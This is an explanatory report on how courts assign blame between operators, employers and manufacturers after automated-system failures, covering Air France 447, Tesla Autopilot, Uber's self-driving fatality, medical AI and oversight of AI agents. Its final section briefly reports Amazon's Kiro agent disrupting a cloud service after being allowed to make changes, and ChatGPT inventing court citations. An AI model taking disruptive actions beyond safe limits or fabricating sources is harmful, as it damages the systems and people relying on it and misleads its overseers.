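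Air France noted that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). This is true, but appeal judges overturned both decisions.

Both companies announced that they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, which reviews questions of law and does not hear the evidence again. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the conviction was not yet final. Jakubowicz told Reuters that a third full trial was possible if the court found fault with the judgment.

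What counts as a "certain" link is an obvious question for the Cour de cassation. The companies might also invoke its 2017 decision requiring judges to identify the body or representative behind a company's fault. The Paris court's summary names none, so that argument would depend on whether the full judgment does.

### What a fine of 225,000 euros corrects

Airbus (2026) reported revenue of 73.4 billion euros for 2025, so it takes in the amount of the fine about every 97 seconds. The fine comes to less than 1,000 euros for each of the 228 people who died. No large manufacturer would change a design or retrain pilots to avoid a penalty of that size. Damage to its reputation may matter more. Airbus shares were down 3 per cent on the afternoon of the ruling, according to Boursorama's *Airbus se pourvoit en cassation après sa condamnation*. That loss in market value was far larger than the fine,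 but share prices move for many reasons, and one afternoon's fall is weak evidence of lasting harm.

The conviction also came too late to prompt the main safety changes. Regulators made airlines replace the probes soon after the crash, and training for loss of airspeed at high altitude also followed the crash. Reuters reported that analysts did not expect the ruling to change regulators' views of the accident.

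The conviction's main effect so far is to change the official account of who was to blame. In 2019 the official account was that the crew had caused the crash and nobody else had a criminal case to answer. If the conviction stands, companies in France will find it harder to defend themselves by blaming a crew they failed to prepare, or by citing a regulator's acceptance of their assessment. The fine is trivial, but the conviction is a real correction for the pilots' families and for other pilots.

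Another Paris court has since reached a similar result. On 28 September 2026 it convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight in Mali, which killed all 116 people on board. Nobody had switched on the anti-icing system, ice crystals formed on pressure sensors, and the engines automatically lost power. The court imposed the same maximum fine and found that negligence in Swiftair's training had "certainly contributed to the accident", according to MyJoyOnline's *Families welcome guilty verdict over Mali crash that killed 116*.

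According to HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă*, the judges in the Swiftair case rejected some of the prosecution's arguments about training but found that the captain's skills had not been properly checked and that the crew had not flown enough refresher flights after a period of inactivity. Such lapses are easier to prove than a manufacturer's failure to foresee how a confusing set of messages would affect a crew. Swiftair denied the charges and had ten days to appeal.

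Neither conviction was against an individual manager. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son on Air France 447 and leads an association of victims' families in Brazil, was outraged that no executive was held accountable for the crash. Prosecuting individuals in such cases is difficult in France. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, killing 113 people, the courts cleared the manager responsible for the aircraft at its manufacturer, Aérospatiale. Philippin reports that tyres had burst in 67 earlier incidents, piercing a fuel tank in seven, but that the failure to strengthen the tanks was not serious enough for a conviction.

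The same rules would have treated a surviving pilot more harshly. If the pilot flying Air France 447 had lived, prosecutors could have argued that he caused the deaths directly, and ordinary negligence would then have been enough to convict him. The stricter test would have protected an Airbus engineer who had helped keep the failure graded "major".

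## How civil courts divide fault between operator, employer and manufacturer

Civil courts award much larger sums than the 225,000 euros the Paris court fined each company. To compensate people for a loss, they have to decide who was at fault and who pays, and the answers can be very different. A jury can put most of the fault on a pilot who never pays anything. In Florida in 2025, a jury found a manufacturer one-third at fault but awarded damages against it of almost twice the victims' total loss.

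### How a court finds fault

Plaintiffs can sue a pilot, an airline or a manufacturer for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm. They can usually also claim that a manufacturer's product was defective. Under the US rule known as strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it took every care.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and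 that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Neither test requires a product to be foolproof. Poor warnings can also make a product defective, though a manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger.

Both tests depend on what the manufacturer could foresee. If people who monitor automation predictably stop paying attention, a design that makes no allowance for this can be defective. Boeing, however, assumed in its hazard assessment for MCAS that pilots would notice and respond.

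In US courts, a manufacturer may argue that the operator's mistake was a superseding cause, much as Airbus argued in Paris that the pilots broke the causal chain. If this defence succeeds, the manufacturer owes nothing. But it normally fails if the manufacturer should have expected the mistake, and one injury can legally have several "proximate" causes, meaning causes close enough to the harm to carry liability.

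When more than one party is liable, most American juries assign each a percentage of the fault, under the rule of comparative fault. Other rules then determine how much each party pays.

### Who pays when the pilot is 60 per cent at fault

Suppose an aircraft crashes and the passengers' families lose $100 million between them. A jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the pilot and 40 per cent to the manufacturer.

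Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the families can collect the full $100 million from either one, and whichever pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the other. American states use different rules, and many mix the two.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm caused by an employee's fault at work, so an airline owes its pilot's share. A private pilot has no employer to pay that share. The table shows how much each party ends up paying, in millions of dollars, when the pilot works for an airline and when the pilot is a private owner with $5 million of insurance and no other money.

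| Rule | Airline pays | Manufacturer pays | Private pilot pays | Manufacturer pays | Families go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 60 | 40 | 5 | 40 | 55 |
| Joint and several liability | 60 | 40 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Pilot's mistake is a superseding cause | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 |

The first two columns apply to the airline pilot and the last three to the private one. When an airline employs the pilot, the families receive full damages under all three rules and the pilot pays nothing. Some employers can legally recover the money from the employee, but few employees could pay such a sum. Blaming an employed pilot therefore mostly moves the cost from the manufacturer and its insurers to the airline and its insurers. Each percentage point of fault shifts $1 million between the two companies, so the airline has a strong reason to defend its crew.

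On international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 moves more of the cost to the airline. The airline must compensate passengers up to a set limit, whoever was at fault. Above that limit it must still pay unless it proves that it and its employees and agents were not negligent, or that someone else was solely to blame. It can try to recover money from the manufacturer.

Assigning fault to the pilot hurts the pilot's side most when the pilot's family sues. If the family claims $5 million from the manufacturer for the pilot's death and the court finds the pilot 60 per cent at fault, some states cut the award to $2 million, and others award nothing because the pilot was mostly at fault.

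The division of fault also affects design. Suppose a safeguard costing $70 million would have prevented the crash and saved $100 million in losses. The safeguard is worth fitting, but a manufacturer that expects to pay only $40 million of those losses saves money by leaving it out. The airline would gain more from the safeguard, but it can't usually redesign an aircraft. Making the manufacturer pay for everything would correct its incentive, but would give the airline less reason to spend money on training. Liability is only one incentive, since companies also worry about lost sales and regulators.

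### Boeing's promise not to blame the pilots

Families of people who died on Ethiopian Airlines 302 sued Boeing in a federal court in Illinois. On 10 November 2021, Boeing and all but two of the families filed a stipulation, a binding agreement on how to settle the claims. Boeing admitted that it had produced an aircraft with "an unsafe condition" that was a proximate cause of the families' losses, according to a Seattle Times story carried by AviationPros. It also agreed not to blame the captain or first officer, or to seek a reduction in damages on the ground that they were negligent. FlightGlobal noted the "sharp contrast" with Boeing's statements soon after the crash.

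Boeing agreed not to argue that the pilots were at fault. AviationPros' story goes too far when it also states that Boeing "explicitly agreed that the pilots were not at fault". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021) limits Boeing's acceptance of liability to these lawsuits, and no judge or jury in them examined what the crew had done.

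Boeing may have given up little by making the promise. In Illinois, a defendant with at least 25 per cent of the fault can generally be liable for the whole loss. By 2021 there was so much evidence against MCAS that Boeing could hardly have hoped for a share below 25 per cent. If the Illinois rule had applied, blaming the crew would not have reduced what the families could collect from Boeing. It could only have helped Boeing recover some of the money from the airline.

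In return, Boeing avoided punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a plaintiff. The agreement also ended discovery on liability, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Judge Jorge Alonso approved the terms on 15 November. He limited any trial to the amount of compensation and dismissed the claims against two suppliers, Rosemount Aerospace and Rockwell Collins.

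The families had good reasons to accept. They no longer had to prove that Boeing was at fault. Boeing also gave up trying to send foreign families' claims to their home countries, where damages would have been far lower, and agreed that nationality would not affect the amounts. The families' lawyers could still use the flight recorder data to show a jury what the passengers went through.

Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, called the result "a collective slap on Boeing's wing". His great-niece, Samya Rose Stumo, died in the crash, and her family was one of the two that had not signed. Nader objected that Boeing's insurers would pay the compensation, whereas Boeing would have had to pay punitive damages itself. He also criticised the decision to give up questioning Boeing's top executives under oath.

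The main loss to the public record was the chance for the families' lawyers to press Boeing's leaders on who made the decisions and why, although congressional investigators had already published a great deal about MCAS in 2020. The agreement also ended the best chance of a court hearing evidence about the pilots. It protected them from Boeing's accusations without clearing them, and a year later the American and French investigators were still criticising the crew.

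In the settlement, Boeing accepted responsibility for the full compensation, with no reduction for the crew's mistakes, which gives it a strong incentive to design for pilots who respond late. Insurance weakens that incentive, although insurers may charge more after a large claim. The bigger limitation is that Boeing chose these terms after two crashes with the same cause, and a manufacturer with a better chance of blaming the crew would have less reason to offer them.

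### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined automatic steering with cruise control that kept a distance from the car ahead. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

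The case against McGee is strong. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew the car did not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job. The junction was in clear view for at least the last 1,000 feet. The operators at Three Mile Island had confusing instruments to interpret, but McGee only had to look up. He had too much control to be a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

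But Tesla had considerable warning that McGee was a poor supervisor. In three months of ownership, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off automatic steering because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had one strikeout earlier on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

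Tesla's manual also stated that the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed it on Card Sound Road. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors already did this with Super Cruise, according to the plaintiffs.

The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car neither braked nor sounded an alarm. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

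Before McGee bought the car, Tesla had released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", an unusually frank description of someone kept in place to take responsibility. There is no evidence that McGee saw the video, and he did not think statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced his purchase.

### Why the judge let a jury decide

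Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end *Benavides v. Tesla* before trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. She refused in June 2025 because, in her view, a jury could reasonably find that both McGee and Tesla had substantially contributed to it. McGee had admitted his own fault, but he had also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. The plaintiffs' experts had given evidence that the design made drivers complacent.

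Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn, since everyone knows that it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom asked instead whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision. She thought reasonable people could disagree about that, given what Tesla and Musk had claimed about it.

She did dismiss a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot. Florida allows that claim only from people who relied on the statement themselves, and Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Bystanders like them therefore cannot sue for misrepresentation when a manufacturer's exaggerations endanger them, but they can still use the same statements to argue that the warnings were inadequate.

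The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case was the link between the design and McGee's behaviour. Mary Cummings, one of their experts, conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. She had no study showing that drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers do. Bloom did not settle this question in her decision, because at that stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favour.

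### How 33 per cent became $243 million

On 1 August 2025, the jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) explains. Florida largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006, so Tesla owed only its own share:

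| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, so he did not have to pay the $86.43 million that matched his share. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could also have collected that money from Tesla, usually less some credit for the settlement. Several liability can be hard on victims in cases like this one, where two-thirds of the fault fell on the person with far less money.

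The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the total to about $243 million. To award them, it needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In Florida cases about car defects, the conduct has to show a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. The judge told jurors to consider what Tesla knew, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had, but not to choose an amount that would ruin it financially.

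*Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, from Marquette University Law School, describes the verdict as a warning that a "blame the driver" strategy may fail with juries. The strategy partly worked. The jury assigned the driver twice Tesla's share of the fault, which saved Tesla $86 million in compensation, but it still punished Tesla for its own conduct.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). In a motion that August, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It argued that the jury had given Angulo more than the $54 million his side requested, and that irrelevant evidence about Musk, other crashes and the handling of the car's data had inflamed jurors. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as quoted in Insurance Journal's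 *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The arguments on appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, in case No. 26-10858. It argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs respond that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

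Business groups have filed the fullest public arguments for Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other trade associations, concentrates on three features the plaintiffs said the car lacked: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber argues that none of these was standard in 2019, and that Florida law requires courts to judge a product by the technology of its time. Braking for objects outside the lane might also make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and cause a crash behind it.

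The argument is convincing about braking but weaker about restricting where Autopilot can be used. Tesla stressed in its motion that no comparable car in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted, but some may have had one of them. Bloom also cited evidence that Tesla itself could have restricted Autopilot on that road.

The Chamber also warns that jurors who know about a death may think, in hindsight, that any missing safeguard was obviously necessary. The experiments on hindsight support that concern. But hindsight can also make an operator look careless, so the experiments don't show that the jury's division of fault was too harsh on Tesla.

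Tesla has a better chance with the punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court decided in February 2025 that the plaintiff in another Autopilot case could not seek them, because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Federal judges normally have to follow state appeals courts on state law. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it came at an earlier stage, without the evidence she had about what Tesla knew and what other manufacturers could do. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, calls the facts of the two cases materially similar. It argues against punishing a company that met industry standards and tried to reduce the risk when someone else was mainly at fault.

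Even if some punitive damages are allowed, the amount can be challenged. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. Bloom measured the cap from the whole $129 million, which would permit $387 million. The Chamber would measure it from Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would permit $127.71 million. It points out that under Bloom's method, a company 1 per cent at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages.

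The Chamber relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2023), in which Florida's Supreme Court compared a punitive award with the compensation left after a 50 per cent reduction for fault. The case is good support for Tesla but may not be decisive, because the reduction was for the smoker's own fault, whereas Benavides and Angulo had no share in causing the crash. Tesla also argued in its motion that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages here to the amount of the compensatory award against it.

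Curley reported Tesla's latest filing on 9 November 2026. No decision had been reported by early December.

### What the verdict would mean for design

The appeal could change a manufacturer's incentives a great deal, even if the jury's percentages stay the same. The table compares what Tesla would pay with the victims' total loss of $129 million:

| Outcome | Tesla pays | Share of the total loss |
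|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.57 million | 188% |
| The cap applies to Tesla's share | $170.28 million | 132% |
| Punitive damages equal Tesla's share of compensation | $85.14 million | 66% |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | 33% |
| Tesla is not liable | 0 | 0% |

Without punitive damages, a manufacturer in Tesla's position pays for a third of the harm. It would save money by leaving out any safeguard that costs more than a third of the harm it would prevent, even if that harm is much greater than the cost. The incentive to add safeguards may be weakest where drivers are most inattentive, because a jury is likely to assign a more careless driver a larger share of the fault. This is a serious problem if the design encouraged the carelessness.

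With the full punitive award, Tesla would pay more than the whole loss. That might be too much for one crash, but many similar suits were dismissed or settled before any reached a federal jury. A company that often pays little or nothing can still pay too little overall after one very large verdict.

The Chamber's main objection is that such verdicts are an "innovation tax". It suggests that Tesla might have reduced its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance, which could lead to more deaths if the technology prevents more crashes than it causes. This is a real risk, particularly when one court rules out punitive damages over Autopilot and a jury in another awards $200 million, because manufacturers can't plan for a penalty they can't predict. But rather than leave the technology out, Tesla could have limited Autopilot to highways and imposed a longer lockout on a driver with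 23 strikeouts, without taking it away from attentive drivers.

Tesla can also keep cases away from juries by settling them. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A large settlement can still persuade Tesla to change its design, but other manufacturers can't learn how much Tesla paid or how much of the blame a jury would have assigned to the driver.

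## When the supervisor of an AI system is held responsible

Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel of a self-driving test car and take over if it made a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

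### What Uber's software did

The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, was travelling at 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected Herzberg. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
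|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held off braking for one second |
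| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely encountered people doing so.

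Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

Removing the delay would not have been enough, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. In the 1.2 seconds left when the software recognised the danger, braking within that limit would have slowed the car by only about 3.6 metres per second (½ × 5 × 1.2²), or 8 miles an hour.

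The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, got similar results with a dummy on a track. After the crash, Uber ended the interference by changing its radars' frequency.

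### What the NTSB found about Vasquez and Uber

The evidence against Vasquez is strong. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Her phone account was streaming a television show, *The Voice*, for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Unlike the Air France 447 pilots, who had to make sense of contradictory instruments, Vasquez had a clear view of the road.

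Uber had made her job harder. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was there to notice if their attention lapsed. Uber allowed operators to drive for up to 10 hours, with a break after no more than four and a half hours.

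Supervisors could check the video of the operators but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

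The human factors website Visual Expert argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The report calls the 26.5-second glance deliberate but describes her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions are in some tension, but both can be true, because long spells of monitoring make attention drift, while starting a television show is still a choice. However, Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and had already caught 18 using phones, so it could predict that some operators would do so, though not which ones.

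### Why only Vasquez faced a charge

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days, so no civil court ruled on who is liable for such a crash (Fortune, 2018). The criminal case went to neighbouring Yavapai County because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber.

In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so we cannot tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that a conviction was unlikely. Fortune (2019) reports that Polk did advise the police to investigate Vasquez further.

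The case then returned to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, as CKOM reported. County attorney Allister Adel presented it as a distracted driving case in a statement quoted in KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*. Safety advocates objected that the charge left out Vasquez's employer and the car's designers, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

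Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that prosecutors had used the wrong standard. Negligent homicide requires a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The lawyers said the grand jury had compared Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with someone else whose job was to monitor a fully automated one.

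A court that expects a supervisor to be as alert as a driver ignores how supervision weakens attention, so this is a good legal point. It helps Vasquez only if a reasonable supervisor might also have been looking down, which depends on what she was looking at. At her sentencing, her lawyers said she had been reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, and if that is true, her job distracted her.

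But Vasquez had told investigators she was using the tablet, which the tablet's data did not support. The camera had filmed her taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of view, so the video shows where she looked but not what was on the screen.

The motion is less convincing about the NTSB's findings. Kratter and Morrison wrote that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked" the agency's top ten concerns, because the findings about her came ninth and tenth in a list of 19. But the list isn't a ranking, and its second item is praise for the emergency services.

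In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, so no jury settled the dispute over the phones. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

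Vasquez had too much control over the outcome to be a pure example of a moral crumple zone. Charging her was defensible, but charging only her is harder to defend, given what the NTSB had found about Uber by the time of the indictment. The Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of failing to prepare a crew, but the French test for a company is ordinary negligence, which is much easier to prove than a gross deviation.

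### The clinician's dilemma

Prosecutions of supervisors are rare. Most professionals who use AI are more likely to face a negligence claim, in which a court asks whether they acted as a reasonable member of their profession would have. A doctor may be at fault for following a wrong AI recommendation or overriding a correct one.

Suppose an AI reads scans correctly 95 per cent of the time, a doctor is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 scans with a yes-or-no answer, they will disagree on 140. The AI will be right in 95 of those cases and the doctor in 45. Of these 140 patients, 45 will get the wrong answer if the doctor always follows the AI, and 95 will if the doctor always overrides it.

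Following the AI is the better policy here. But each of those 45 patients could truthfully tell a court that the doctor had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. A court that looks at one case at a time may find the doctor careless for following the policy that harms the fewest people. The mock-juror experiments suggest that overriding a correct AI can be even riskier for the doctor.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes the same dilemma for social workers who use algorithms in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the system and a child dies, and for enforcing the system's bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

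*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for AI outputs that they did not create and may not understand well enough. Tom Lawton and colleagues applied the term to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They warned that doctors could become a mere "sense check" on the AI while remaining legally accountable for the decision. A hospital will often have to pay damages for its employees, but the doctor may still face a disciplinary case.

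In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the American law professor Andrew Selbst worried instead that courts might find that the user of an AI system took reasonable care, which would leave the injured patient with no compensation. Negligence depends on what a person could reasonably foresee, and an AI system's errors are often hard to foresee. People also have a limited ability to check a system while using it.

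Selbst's concern and the liability sink are opposite predictions about the same law. A standard formula in American negligence law helps to show what they turn on. Under the Learned Hand formula, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose checking an AI's recommendation costs $50 of a doctor's time, and an error that the check would catch does $200,000 of harm. If such errors occur once in 10,000 recommendations, the expected harm (P × L) is $20 and the doctor may reasonably skip the check. If they occur once in 1,000, it is $200 and skipping the check is negligent. The doctor usually can't know which error rate is right, although the developer might.

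Some checks are also impossible. As Htin points out, a hospital may buy an AI because it can detect patterns that doctors can't see. The burden of checking it is then effectively infinite, so under the formula the doctor should not be held liable. But once a court knows there was an error, it can easily assume that a careful person would have caught it. If courts do this, doctors become liability sinks.

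### The named overseer in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and many medical devices. Article 14 requires the company that develops the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

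Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

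The Act places these duties on organisations and does not fine an employee for overseeing a system badly. But if a hospital assigns a particular nurse to oversee a system, a lawyer, manager or journalist can ask that nurse why nobody stopped it. The risk of being held responsible is greater for a self-employed professional, who may count as both the organisation using the system and the person overseeing it.

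The same article can protect the overseer. The Act leaves most rules about cars to other legislation, but Vasquez's job is a useful test of Article 26's requirements. Her three weeks of training included motorised dummies that acted as pedestrians, so she was reasonably competent, and she had the authority to take control at any time. But she lacked support, because Uber had removed her colleague, disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and rarely checked on its operators. Under a rule like Article 26, her lawyers could have argued that Uber had broken a specific legal duty to her.

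How much protection this gives depends on how courts and regulators interpret "necessary support". The Act does not limit how long a person may monitor a system or how many decisions they may review in an hour. An organisation could train an overseer, give them a stop button and then assign them far more work than anyone could check. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

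### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, make the workload problem worse. Many ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. If an engineer supervises five agents and each asks 60 times a day, spending two minutes on each request would take 10 hours. Spending ten seconds on each would take 50 minutes, but the engineer can't examine much in ten seconds. Either way, the records will show that the engineer approved all 300 requests.

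Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, which is sensible if errors are easy to reverse but dangerous otherwise.

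Amazon's explanation of a service failure, like early explanations of air crashes, blamed the operator. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services in December 2025, after engineers let it make changes. Amazon said the cause was "user error", not AI, because someone had set the access controls wrongly. That may well be true of the controls, but Amazon then began requiring a second person to review such changes, so it evidently thought its own safeguards needed work too.

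Sometimes it is fair to hold the person responsible. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case because their filings cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the three had added the citations without checking them. The judge did not punish their firm, which had warned its lawyers about this risk. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, is trained to do so and controls what goes into the filing, while an engineer with 300 requests to approve has much less control.

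*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that many current approaches to AI safety, including monitoring after a system's release, shift control of risk to operators and users. Lawmakers may do the same. A California proposal that Htin cites would require a person to approve an AI's actions in critical infrastructure before the AI carries them out. If the bill did not also limit the number of approvals per person, people could end up approving a great many actions with very little checking.

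### What counts as reasonable oversight

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human to be involved without deciding what that person is there to do. They distinguished nine roles, including correcting errors, keeping things running when the system fails, slowing a decision down, treating the people affected with dignity, and being accountable for the result.

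A supervisor who has to correct an AI system's errors needs time, information and skill, while one who is there only to be held accountable just has to be identifiable. If a law doesn't specify which role the supervisor has, an employer can appoint someone without giving them the means to correct errors, and a court can later judge that person as if correcting errors had been their job.

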